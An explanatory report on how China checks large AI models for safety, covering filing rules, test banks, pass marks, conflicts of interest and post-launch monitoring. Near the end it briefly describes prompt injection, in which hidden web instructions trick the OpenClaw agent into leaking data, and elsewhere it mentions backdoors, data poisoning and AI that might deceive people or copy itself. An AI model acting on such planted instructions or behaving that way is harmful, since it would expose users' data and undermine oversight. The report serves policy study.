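# Who should check the safety of large AI models: developers, vendors, universities or the state? China's division of labour and its conflicts of interest

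## What does a safety check consist of, and who can carry it out?

A large AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text, images or sound and can answer questions or produce new material on request. Its output can be false, harmful or illegal, so someone has to check it before the public gets access and keep checking while people use it. The developer, a commercial testing firm, a university, a ministry's laboratory or the regulator can do this. China made the check a condition of launch through the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which require any provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a safety assessment and file with the authorities.

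For *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the author posed as a start-up of Peking University students who had fine-tuned Qwen, an open model from the technology company Alibaba. Anyone can download and change an open model. Fine-tuning means training a model further on one's own data, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Suppose the students want to launch a chatbot.

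Any checks Alibaba ran on Qwen were on a different model from the one the students now have. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a commercial filing agent, products with fine-tuned weights require full filing (备案), in which the provider submits its model to the cyberspace authorities before launch. A product that just calls an already filed model over the internet usually needs only the lighter registration (登记), which the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes in similar terms. The students' model therefore needs its own safety check.

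### Six tasks

The check breaks into six tasks: setting the standard, building the test, running it, judging the result, paying for it and enforcing the outcome.

Setting the standard means deciding which answers count as unsafe and how many of them a chatbot may give. China's technical rules on this, the Basic Requirements, exist in two versions. The first is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards. The second is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025. Both list the same 31 kinds of risk, from incitement to subvert the state to breaches of privacy, and require at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers to be free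 of all 31. The 2025 version names 41 drafting organisations, more than half of them companies. One is Alibaba's cloud business, so the group whose model the students adapted helped to write the rules for checking it.

Next, someone has to write the questions, because the Basic Requirements contain none. They call for a test bank, a stored set of questions to put to the model. Under the 2025 version, the bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14, and the builder must update it at least once a month. The minimums for individual risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the builder can choose what the remaining 870 cover. The rules also set no level of difficulty, so a builder can meet every minimum with questions that any model would handle safely.

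A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a common scoring method, used to compare many models. One example is SALAD-Bench, from the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Providers build their own question banks for their own assessments, so the results can't be compared in this way. If the students' chatbot scores 95 per cent on their questions and a rival's scores 91 per cent on different ones, the scores don't show which chatbot is safer. A published benchmark makes the comparison possible, but a developer can train a model on its questions beforehand.

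To run the test, a tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random for human marking and at least 1,000 for automatic marking, puts them to the model and records the answers. Most chatbots have a guardrail, software around the model that filters what goes in or comes out. The tester needs access to the model without it, because the 2025 Basic Requirements apply the 90 per cent mark to what the model itself produces, before any such processing. A tester who has only the public chat window cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one behind a good filter. The students can switch off their own filter and test the model directly.

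Testers then have to decide whether each answer falls under one of the 31 risks. Human readers can do this, but they are slow, so testers also use keyword lists and classification models, which sort text into categories. Testers can also use one model to judge another. ChinaTalk reports that BotSmart, a Chinese safety firm, uses its own model to evaluate the output of other models.

Using a model to judge the answers makes it cheap to mark thousands of them, but the judging model makes mistakes too. Suppose a chatbot gives 140 unsafe answers out of 1,000, a true score of 86 per cent. If the judge misses a third of them, the recorded score is about 91 per cent, and the chatbot passes the 90 per cent mark. The 2025 Basic Requirements call for a classification model that covers all 31 risks but set no minimum accuracy for it. They also require the human-marked sample to reach 90 per cent, which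 helps, though the human markers may be the provider's own staff, applying marking rules that the provider wrote.

Safety checks also cost money. Vendors quoted the supposed students ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (roughly US$2,000 to US$11,000) for help with a full filing. Whoever pays usually chooses the tester and can choose a different one next time.

The last task is enforcement, which gives the others their force. The regulator can reject a filing. Once a service is running, the Interim Measures let the authorities warn the provider, order it to correct a fault within a set time and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. Merits and Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that in the first phase of one campaign, the cyberspace authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules.

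For the students' chatbot, a standards committee and its company drafters set the pass mark, the students or a vendor build and run the test, a third firm's software may do the marking, the students pay, and the regulator handles enforcement. "Who should test?" is therefore six questions, and the answers can differ. A university that runs a test bank written by the developer will find only the faults the developer thought to ask about. Even a regulator with strong enforcement powers learns little if it reads only reports in which the provider did the judging.

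### When the check takes place, and who does it

A pre-launch check is a test or review completed before a model or service is released to the public. An in-operation check, which a different tester may carry out, is the monitoring, retesting or inspection of a service that people already use. The students' 1,000 sampled questions are part of the pre-launch check. If the students later monitor the chatbot's inputs for attacks or retest it after a major update, they are doing in-operation checks.

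A self-assessment is a safety assessment that a provider carries out on its own product. The 2024 Basic Requirements let the provider do this or entrust the work to a "third-party assessment agency". An in-house report must be signed by the firm's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. All of them act for the firm, and the legal representative may also sign in one of the other two roles, so two founders of a student start-up can sign off the whole report.

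In paid vendor testing, the provider hires a commercial firm to do some or all of the work. The 2024 Basic Requirements would count that firm as a third party, because neither version requires third parties to be independent. In the stricter sense, a third-party assessment comes from a body that neither built the model nor depends on it commercially. A university that tests the chatbot with its own research money meets this definition, but a vendor whose income comes from the students and firms like theirs does not. Some institutes fall in between because they have no stake in the model but charge its developer for the test, which readers of their results need to know.

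### What anquan covers

The Chinese word in the title of both versions, 安全 (*anquan*), means both "safety" and "security". The drafters' own English title uses "security" ("basic security requirements"), but the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety" because they judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate sabotage. The term is broader than either translation suggests. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that it ranges from the cybersecurity of AI models to the control of politically sensitive content.

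Political content heads the list of 31 risks. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", has eight entries, including subversion of state power, harm to the national image and damage to national unity, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. At 50 questions each, these eight account for at least 400 of the 1,130 prescribed questions. The other risks are more familiar abroad: discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine.

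The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, examined sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard and partly written by a key body involved in drafting it. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The group also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock statements about government policy and named no programme, while Alibaba's Qwen3 named some. One question to three models is thin evidence of how they behave in general, but it illustrates the problem that an evasive answer can count as safe under the Chinese list and as a fault under someone else's.

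*Anquan* is a broad term, but a check that covers it may not examine the most severe dangers in depth. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could give serious help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, or escape human control. The 2024 Basic Requirements tell providers to watch for such risks but include no test for them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, noted that the first draft of the national standard had dropped the passage on long-term risks. None of the 31 entries in the final version names them either. The students' chatbot could therefore get a perfect score without being asked about pathogens.

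### The Chinese bodies

Six official bodies recur throughout the Chinese system.

| Body | Part in safety checks | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Receives filings and leads the regulation of AI services | The Communist Party leadership |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes and regulates the industry | The State Council, China's cabinet |
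| Ministry of Public Security | Runs the police; its Third Research Institute helped draft both versions of the Basic Requirements | The State Council |
| TC260 | Writes the cybersecurity and AI safety standards | The Standardization Administration formally, with the CAC guiding its AI work |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Tests models and manages an AI industry alliance | MIIT |
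| CNCERT | Coordinates the national response to computer emergencies; helped draft both versions | The CAC |

Accounts differ on who oversees TC260 and the CAC. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* places TC260 inside the national standards body, whose name the committee carries, while Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC. The China Media Project puts the CAC directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. That may be too simple, because the CAC is also the office of a separate Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. On either account, the CAC answers to the Party rather than to a ministry.

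The Interim Measures do not specify which of these bodies should test. They divide oversight among the internet, industry, police and several other departments according to "their respective duties". According to Sheehan and Singer, the CAC oversees the committee that sets the standard and also enforces that standard. MIIT has its own testing institute and is also responsible for promoting the industry.

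### Five kinds of conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a tester gains or loses by the result it reports. The term describes the tester's position and implies nothing about its honesty. Five kinds matter for AI safety checks:

- Judging one's own work: the students mark their own chatbot's answers and sign the report.
- Depending on the client's fee: a filing vendor that promises a full refund after a rejection earns nothing from a failure.
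- Selling the remedy for the fault one finds: RealAI, a Chinese safety firm, markets both attack tests on models and content filters.
- Competing with the tested firm: Baidu has chatbots of its own and offers safety services to other developers.
- Promoting the industry one inspects: MIIT has to help the AI industry grow, while its institute CAICT tests the industry's models.

These interests don't all favour the same result. A vendor that depends on fees has reason to be lenient. A vendor that sells filters has reason to find faults, at least those its filters can fix, and a competitor has reason to find as many as possible. The refund ties the vendor's income to whether the regulator accepts the paperwork, which may not reflect how the chatbot behaves. ChinaTalk's evidence, which consists of sales conversations and marketing claims, shows that these incentives exist but includes no case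 of a falsified result.

Separating roles is the ordinary remedy for conflicts of interest, and both versions of the Basic Requirements apply it to data labelling by forbidding the same person to label a piece of training data and review the label. Neither version has a matching rule for the safety test, so the same people may write the questions, draw up the marking rules and mark the answers. The two versions also do not stop a company from taking several roles at once. Baidu helped to draft both, must have its own models assessed under them, and sells safety services to other firms that face the same assessment.

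## What must be checked in China before a model is launched?

The students' chatbot needs a safety check because of Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which the Chinese central government issued in July 2023. The article covers generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers must carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and file the algorithm under older rules on recommendation algorithms. Article 17 doesn't specify a test or a pass mark, so the CAC and TC260 have supplied those details.

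The Interim Measures don't define "public opinion properties" either. CAICT's *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* (2023) traces the assessment duty to a 2017 regulation on new technology in online news and a 2018 regulation on internet services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. Both grew out of worry about what people would read online, which partly explains why political content comes first in the list of risks. The class of services is wide in practice. In September and October 2026 it included three generative AI services that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human conversation.

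### How the final text narrowed the draft

The CAC's April 2023 draft went further. Article 6 of *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, would have required anyone offering a generative AI product to the public to submit a security assessment to the CAC beforehand. The final Article 17 limits this duty to services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. It also drops the word "before" and the explicit instruction to submit the assessment to the CAC.

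The final text may narrow the requirement less than it appears to. The draft already required providers to follow the 2018 regulation, whose title restricts it to the same class of services, so a lawyer could have argued for the narrower reading from the start. The absence of the word "before" has also made little difference, since CAICT read the final text as requiring assessments both before launch and during operation.

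A more important change narrowed the scope of Article 2. The draft, in DigiChina's translation, applied to the research and development of generative AI products as well as to public services. The final text explicitly excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). A company can therefore train a model and use it internally without any assessment under the Interim Measures.

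The government softened other duties too. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", while the final text requires only effective measures to make it more accurate. The final text also dropped a fine of ¥10,000 to ¥100,000 and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content. Han Kun Law Offices (2023) concluded that the final version was more tolerant of immature services and put more weight on innovation.

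### From self-assessment to filing number

A filing begins with the provider's own assessment. When the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, providers had no agreed method for doing this. In November, CAICT complained that testers used too many different standards, that developers gamed the scores, and that a model ranked tenth on one list could come near the top of another. Three months later, TC260 published the first version of the Basic Requirements and told providers to use it when they file.

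The 2024 version also sets out the format of the assessment report. For each rule, the provider records whether the service "conforms", "does not conform" or falls outside the rule. A claim of conformity needs supporting evidence. A provider that has used a different safeguard can explain it and offer proof that it works equally well. One that has tried and failed to meet a rule has to describe its plan for meeting it. The report ends by concluding that the service meets the requirements fully, partly or not at all. A provider can therefore submit a report that shows failures, and the 2024 version does not instruct the regulator to reject it.

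The algorithm requires separate paperwork. CAICT lists a self-assessment report on the algorithm's safety, a form containing the information the provider will publish, and details of the data, the model, the risks and the precautions against them. Baidu, for instance, filed the algorithm behind its Wenxin model and linked it to the chatbot and website that use it. The algorithm register falls under the older rules on recommendation algorithms and is distinct from the register of generative AI services, which the CAC keeps under the Interim Measures.

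The provider applies through its local cyberspace office. The filing is complete once the national CAC accepts it, and the service then has a filing number. The CAC's November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires services already open to the public to display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product page.

Officials use their own tests as well as the report. The Financial Times reported in July 2024, citing people involved, that staff from the CAC's local branches were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI. Many of the questions were about politically sensitive subjects. An employee of a firm in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. The sources are unnamed and describe an early stage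 of the system, so they can't show how thorough the tests are today. If their account is right, though, this is the only test in the procedure for which the provider doesn't choose the questions.

Official figures on how long a filing takes are scarce. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports a two-month average for Beijing, from a city government press conference in February 2026. Beijing had by then completed 216 filings, more than any other place in China, and credited the shorter time to one-to-one guidance for applicants.

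That guidance creates a conflict of interest. The local office helps a firm prepare its application and also judges it, while the city presents a high number of filings as an economic success. A local official whose city competes for first place therefore has a reason to want the application to succeed. This does not mean that Beijing lets unsafe models through. Guidance may well improve the models, and the national office still makes the final decision.

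### Registration, and how many services have gone through

Registration does not require the national review. The local cyberspace office handles it, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. The students could probably have registered their chatbot if they had connected it to Alibaba's filed model without changing Qwen's weights.

Skipping a second full test of the same model makes sense, because it would repeat much of the first. But an application can alter how a model behaves without changing its weights. The students might instruct it to play a flirtatious companion, let it search the web, or give it documents to quote from, none of which the original assessment covered.

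By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration. Earlier totals are in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date | Filings completed | Registrations completed |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
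| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2024 and June 2026 are calculated by subtraction from the later totals. In the first ten months of 2026 there were 520 new registrations and 497 new filings, so registration, the lighter route, has overtaken filing in new cases. The national office handled 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day. Local offices do part of the work beforehand, but this pace leaves little time for a long independent investigation of each model.

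ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that the totals are not a count of models or companies. The CAC's notice covers completed filings and gives no number for applications that it refused or that firms withdrew, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from it.

### What the assessment measures

The 31 risks in the Basic Requirements fall into five groups, which the rules cover unevenly. The minimums below follow from the figures the 2025 standard sets for each risk.

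| Group | Risks | Questions in main test bank | Keywords | Questions the model should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 400 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 | 180 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | none set | none set |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | none set | none set |
| Faults in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | 40 | none set | none set |
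| Total | 31 | 1,130 | 2,500 | 340 |

The keyword list must hold at least 10,000 entries, and the provider must update it at least once a week. Testers use it to find forbidden material in training data and in answers.

Besides the main test bank of 2,000 questions, the provider builds two banks to test when the model declines to answer. One holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The other holds at least 500 that it should answer, with at least 20 on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, its history, its heroes and martyrs, gender and health. The second bank is a sensible precaution, because without it a developer could make a chatbot safe by having it decline anything that touches on politics. However, a stock statement of government policy still counts as an answer, so a model can pass without being informative.

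The training data has to pass as well. A provider may not use a source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers the first four groups of risks. The sample sizes and pass marks are nearly the same in both versions of the Basic Requirements:

| Check | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items, at least 96% acceptable | The same, for each medium (text, images, audio, video) |
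| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data, at least 98% acceptable | The same, for each medium |
| Answers, marked by people | 1,000 questions, at least 90% safe | The same |
| Answers, marked by software | 1,000 questions by keyword and another 1,000 by classification model, at least 90% safe in each | 1,000 questions by tools such as these, at least 90% safe |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions, at least 95% refused | The same |
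| Questions to answer | 300 questions, at most 5% refused | The same |

The 2025 version is stricter in some places. Its test banks must cover every language and medium that the service offers, so a tester can no longer examine an image generator through text alone. It adds rules for models that run on a phone and requires providers to check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It is less strict in other places, requiring two samples of answers instead of three and dropping an assessment of the supply chain for chips and software.

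The legal status of the numbers changed too. The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, not a mandatory one. The 90 per cent mark is in the main text of the 2025 standard, but the sizes of the test banks, the samples and the refusal marks are all in an appendix labelled "for reference". In the 2024 document, the refusal marks were in the main text, while the sizes of the banks were recommendations that could not affect the overall conclusion. A provider that ignored these figures would probably still have trouble with its filing, since the 2025 standard is meant to support filing and registration, but the pressure would come from the reviewing official rather than the standard itself.

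The appendix to the 2025 standard describes 22 items to assess, but the assessor puts test questions to the model or the service for only two of them. For the rest, the assessor mostly reads policies, samples records, interviews staff or looks at what the website displays. Such checks can uncover real faults, such as stolen training data or a complaints line that nobody answers, but they also favour firms with good paperwork. Georgetown University's translators doubt how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release new models.

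### May the provider choose its assessor?

The 2024 document allowed either self-assessment or assessment by an outside agency, and nothing in the text made the choice depend on the model's size or the danger it posed. Responsible managers had to sign only in-house assessments.

The 2025 standard omits the clauses on this choice and on signatures. Its requirements are for providers, but it is also meant as a reference for "third-party evaluation institutions", which suggests that both routes remain open. Article 17 does not rule out either.

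Neither version requires the outside agency to be accredited, meaning formally recognised by an official body as competent to do the work. Neither version lists approved agencies, sets a test of their skill or bars them from assessing clients to whom they sell other services. The Interim Measures place one duty on everyone who takes part in an assessment, which is to keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential. That duty protects the provider and the state but doesn't help users find out whether the assessor was competent.

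Because providers can choose between an in-house and an outside assessment, a small firm can buy skills it lacks, and a large one can use the engineers who know the model best. But both kinds of report have the same standing under these rules, so a provider has no regulatory reason to pay for a more independent opinion. The rules also leave room for agents to sell help with filing, preparing the assessment as well as the forms.

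### How much a 90 per cent pass proves

Suppose the students test their chatbot with 1,000 questions and it gives an unsafe answer 8 per cent of the time. It passes if no more than 100 answers are unsafe. If each answer has the same independent chance *p* of being unsafe (here 0.08), the probability of passing is the sum of C(1000, k) × *p*^k × (1 − *p*)^(1000 − k) for every k from 0 to 100, where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of 1,000.

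If *p* is 8 per cent, the students should expect about 80 unsafe answers, give or take 9, and the chatbot passes 99 times out of 100. If *p* is 12 per cent, the expected number is about 120, give or take 10, and the chatbot passes fewer than 3 times out of 100. It also has to pass a second sample, marked by software, which lowers its chances further. With the smallest permitted bank, each sample covers half of all the questions, so luck matters even less, and a chatbot at 12 per cent has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of passing a single sample.

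So a sample of 1,000 is large enough to tell these two chatbots apart. The refusal test is less precise because it uses only 300 questions. A model that answers 7 per cent of the questions it should refuse still has about one chance in ten of passing, even though the limit is 5 per cent.

Luck becomes a bigger problem when the provider runs the test itself. A chatbot with 11 per cent unsafe answers passes on a single sample about 17 per cent of the time. With ten fresh samples from a large bank, its chance of passing at least once is about 84 per cent. Neither version of the Basic Requirements limits the number of attempts or requires the provider to report failed ones. An outside body that drew the sample once and published the result would remove this problem without changing the questions or the pass mark.

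The average also doesn't show which risks the unsafe answers involve. If a sample covered all 31 risks evenly, each would get about 32 questions. A chatbot that failed every question on one risk and no others would score almost 97 per cent. One that failed every question on three risks and no others would still pass, with just over 90 per cent.

The nine risks in the last two groups, which include privacy, defamation, harm to health and wrong medical information, need only 20 questions each, or 180 in a bank of 2,000 (9 per cent). A chatbot that answered all 180 unsafely and every other question safely would score about 91 per cent, just above the 90 per cent pass mark, and would pass a random sample roughly 95 times out of 100. It could pass because the rules set a minimum number of questions for each risk but no minimum score for any of them.

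No real chatbot is likely to fail in exactly this pattern, but the calculation shows where the test is weak. Testers could calculate a score for each risk without extra work, because they already have to sort unsafe answers by type. The smallest groups would need more questions, though, since about ten on medical errors are too few for a reliable score.

### Who does which task

TC260 organises the writing of the standard, and the national standards authorities issue it. The provider builds the test bank, runs the test or pays an outside agency to run it, and bears the cost of the assessment either way. The CAC handles enforcement and can refuse to complete a filing, while local offices can do the same for registrations.

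Judging the result is the only task the provider shares with the state, because officials read the report and, according to press accounts, question the model themselves. If their questions are hard and change often, a provider gains little from an easy test bank of its own. But if officials mostly check that the file is complete, the provider has in effect examined itself. The CAC's notice on completed filings includes no scores or test questions, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to what happens. Even a summary of the most common reasons for refusal would help, and it need not reveal any company's secrets.

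### Dangers that the rules leave out

The gap in coverage of dangerous capabilities starts with the Interim Measures, which do not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks by AI. They also have no provision on systems that escape human control.

The 2024 document came closest. It told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But this sentence was in Chapter 4, and the safety assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8, so a provider could report that it met all the requirements without having examined any of these risks. The 2025 standard omits the sentence.

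Testers are not required to ask about nerve agents or pathogens, though they could do so under several of the 31 risks, including the promotion of terrorism, threats to national security, harm to another person's health and any other content that the law prohibits. Some testers may include such questions, but a test bank about terrorist propaganda would also satisfy the rule on terrorism.

Better questions would not close the gap either, because the 90 per cent mark is based on how often a model gives an unsafe answer, regardless of how much damage the answer could do. If ten questions in a sample of 1,000 asked for help with a weapon and the model supplied a usable method every time, its score would fall by one percentage point, the same as if it had produced ten insults about someone's home province.

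A dangerous-capability test must establish what a model can do when a skilled and determined person pushes it. That takes experts in the field, many attempts at the same task and often tools, such as a computer on which the model can try out an attack. Testers learn little about this from a refusal to answer a blunt question, especially with an open model, because anyone who downloads it can train it further and may be able to stop it from refusing. The students changed Qwen's weights to build a chatbot, and someone with worse intentions could also change them.

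The rules also apply too late for such dangers. The Interim Measures apply when a provider offers a service to the public, and Article 2 excludes earlier testing and in-house use. A model that can break into computer systems could already cause harm during that period. The Chinese developer alone decides whether to test for dangerous capabilities at that stage, what to test and whether to tell anyone the results.

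## What must be checked in China while a model is in operation?

Suppose the students' chatbot gets its filing number and attracts 100,000 users a month, who each ask 30 questions. It then gives 3 million answers a month, whereas testers marked about 2,000 before launch. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, for instance because it encourages suicide when a user mentions it, the chatbot gives 300 dangerous answers a month. An inspector who put 1,000 similar questions to it would have only about a 10 per cent chance of getting even one. The students are more likely to find them because they can search the conversations.

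### What the provider has to keep doing

Regulations set the binding duties. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop producing and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn the user or restrict or end their access, then keep records and report to the authorities. Article 15 requires providers to offer an easy way to complain and publish a complaints procedure with a time limit for replies.

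An older regulation on "deep synthesis", China's term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video, also applies to chatbots. In force since January 2023, it requires providers to review user inputs and the service's outputs, by software or by hand, and to keep logs. TC260's 2025 standard adds detail, but as a recommended standard it has less legal force.

| Task | Binding regulations | 2025 standard (recommended) |
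|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Review what users enter | Monitor continuously for attacks, such as attempts to steal data; detect users who keep entering forbidden material |
| Outputs | Review what the service produces | Employ monitoring staff in numbers that suit the size of the service |
| Unlawful output | Stop and remove it, correct the model, report | Fix safety problems promptly, for example by fine-tuning |
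| Complaints | Provide an easy channel, publish the procedure and time limit, reply | Offer at least one channel, such as telephone or email, and set a time limit |
| Keyword lists and test banks | Maintain a library for recognising unlawful content | Update keywords weekly and test banks monthly (in the appendix "for reference") |
| Major changes | Reassess in certain cases; file changes to the algorithm's details | Repeat the in-house assessment after important updates |

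None of these texts specifies how many live answers a provider must sample, or how often. The 90 per cent mark applies to the raw model, so it does not limit the share of unsafe answers that get past the guardrail and reach users. The duty to correct and report begins only when the provider discovers a fault, so a firm that searches its logs carelessly will have less to report than one that searches them well.

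Much of the monitoring in the standard targets users rather than the model. The provider looks for attackers and for people who repeatedly type forbidden material, and it must announce in advance what will get them suspended. If a patient asks an honest question and the model gives the wrong dose, neither check detects the error. The monitoring staff may notice it, but a patient who believes the answer has no reason to complain.

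Some of the rules on reassessing a service after a change are binding. The 2018 regulation behind Article 17 requires a new assessment when new technology or a marked rise in users greatly changes a service's power to sway opinion or mobilise people. It also requires one when harmful information spreads in a way that shows the existing safeguards to be inadequate. It gives no numerical thresholds. The 2025 standard calls for a new in-house assessment after "important" updates but doesn't define the word. If the students replace their model with one built on a newer version of Qwen, that is surely an important update. If they only rewrite the instructions that give the chatbot its personality, they could argue either way, although users may notice that change more.

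The provider must also keep its algorithm filing up to date. Han Kun Law Offices point out that the duty covers changes and cancellations as well as the first filing. These updates keep the register accurate but don't involve testing the model.

### What counts as an incident

TC260 published a guide to AI emergencies on 22 September 2025. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, the guide covers three types of incident. Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output, including advice on hacking or stealing data. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data with material that makes a model misbehave. The third type is cyberattacks, such as altering the model or overloading the service.

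The guide grades incidents on four levels by the importance of the affected service or data, the loss to the business and the harm to society. Level 1, "especially major", would include large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Level 2, "major", would include a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Levels 3 and 4 are "significant" and "general". If the students' chatbot exposed thousands of private conversations about users' health, that would probably be a level 2 data incident.

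Providers should prepare by setting up a response team, holding drills and keeping their test libraries up to date. While the service runs, they should monitor inputs, outputs, traffic and the model's parameters in real time, with automatic alerts. When something goes wrong, they classify the incident and contain it, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model. They also notify regulators if the incident is significant. An audit follows, and the provider revises its plans and training.

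The guide has little legal force. TC260's secretariat describes its practice guides as technical documents that spread knowledge of standards and offer practical guidance, so skipping the drills is not in itself an offence. Reporting unlawful content, however, is a legal duty under the Interim Measures.

The guide also leaves the first judgement of severity to the provider, which has a conflict of interest. Social harm is hard to measure, and a firm that rates a leak as "general" may avoid a report and some bad publicity. Of the dangers that the filing rules leave out, the guide briefly mentions AI-driven cyberattacks but not loss of control or other dangerous misuse.

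### Companions and other human-like services

Providers of companion chatbots have more specific duties. The *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026, have been binding since 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of conversation and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The students' chatbot would be covered if it played a user's girlfriend, but not if it helped with homework. The students may not offer the girlfriend role to minors.

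Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules in English, and the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated the full text into Japanese. Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a safety assessment in any of these cases:

- It launches a human-like service or adds a human-like function.
- New technology or a new application substantially changes the service.
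- The service has at least 1 million registered users or at least 100,000 monthly active users.
- There is a safety risk that could affect national security, the public interest or the like.
- The CAC or another department has specified a further case.

A provincial or national cyberspace office can also order an assessment. Han Kun Law Offices' summary of the final rules lists the same user thresholds as the December 2025 draft published by the Chinese news site 环球网. The fourth trigger no longer mentions risks to the rights of individuals and organisations, or services that lack safety measures, though the phrase "or the like" may still cover them.

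A service must already be assessed at launch, so the user thresholds in effect require a second assessment once it has grown. The text doesn't specify whether a service that grows from 100,000 monthly users to 10 million needs a third.

The provider carries out the assessment and sends the report to its provincial cyberspace office. Article 22 does not mention an outside assessor, although Article 17 of the same rules lets providers hire a professional body to audit how they handle children's data. The text does not require or forbid hiring one for the safety assessment.

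The assessment differs from the one for filing and has no pass mark. It must cover users' ages and how long they use the service, how the provider recognises and helps users in extreme distress, how it deals with complaints, and whether it has fixed serious problems that it or the authorities found earlier. A test bank can supply very little of this information, most of which has to come from the provider's own records.

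If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm during a conversation, the provider must step in with suitable help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also called for a person to take over the conversation, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In the newsletter's view, the final text removed requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale. That is plausible, since a popular AI companion may have thousands of distressed users at once. But without that requirement, the same software may cause the distress, detect it and respond to it.

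Article 25 also requires app stores to check that a human-like app has its safety assessment and filing in order. If the app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it. This gives the authorities a practical way to stop an app whose provider ignores them. But the store only checks paperwork and isn't required to test the companion by talking to it. A store that takes a share of apps' revenue also loses money when it removes a popular app.

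The provincial office reviews the assessment reports on paper every year and checks the facts. If a provider has not assessed its service properly, the office must set a deadline for a new assessment, and it may inspect the provider's premises if it sees a need. The rules also encourage but do not require providers to test their services in a state-supported "sandbox", a closed environment for trials.

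### OpenClaw: warnings first, tests later

Early in 2026 the authorities had to deal with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer as well as answer questions. Anyone can download OpenClaw and connect it to a model, so, unlike a chatbot run by one company, it had no single Chinese provider responsible for it.

AI Safety in China traces the official response as the AI agent OpenClaw spread. The first warning came on 5 February, when MIIT's National Vulnerability Database warned of "relatively high security risks" in certain versions. In mid-March CNCERT, the computer emergency team, warned of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in web pages trick the agent into leaking data. It also listed malicious plug-ins, known vulnerabilities and the danger that the agent would misunderstand its user. About a week later,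 the Ministry of State Security's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the Chinese nickname for running OpenClaw, warned that the agent could spread misinformation.

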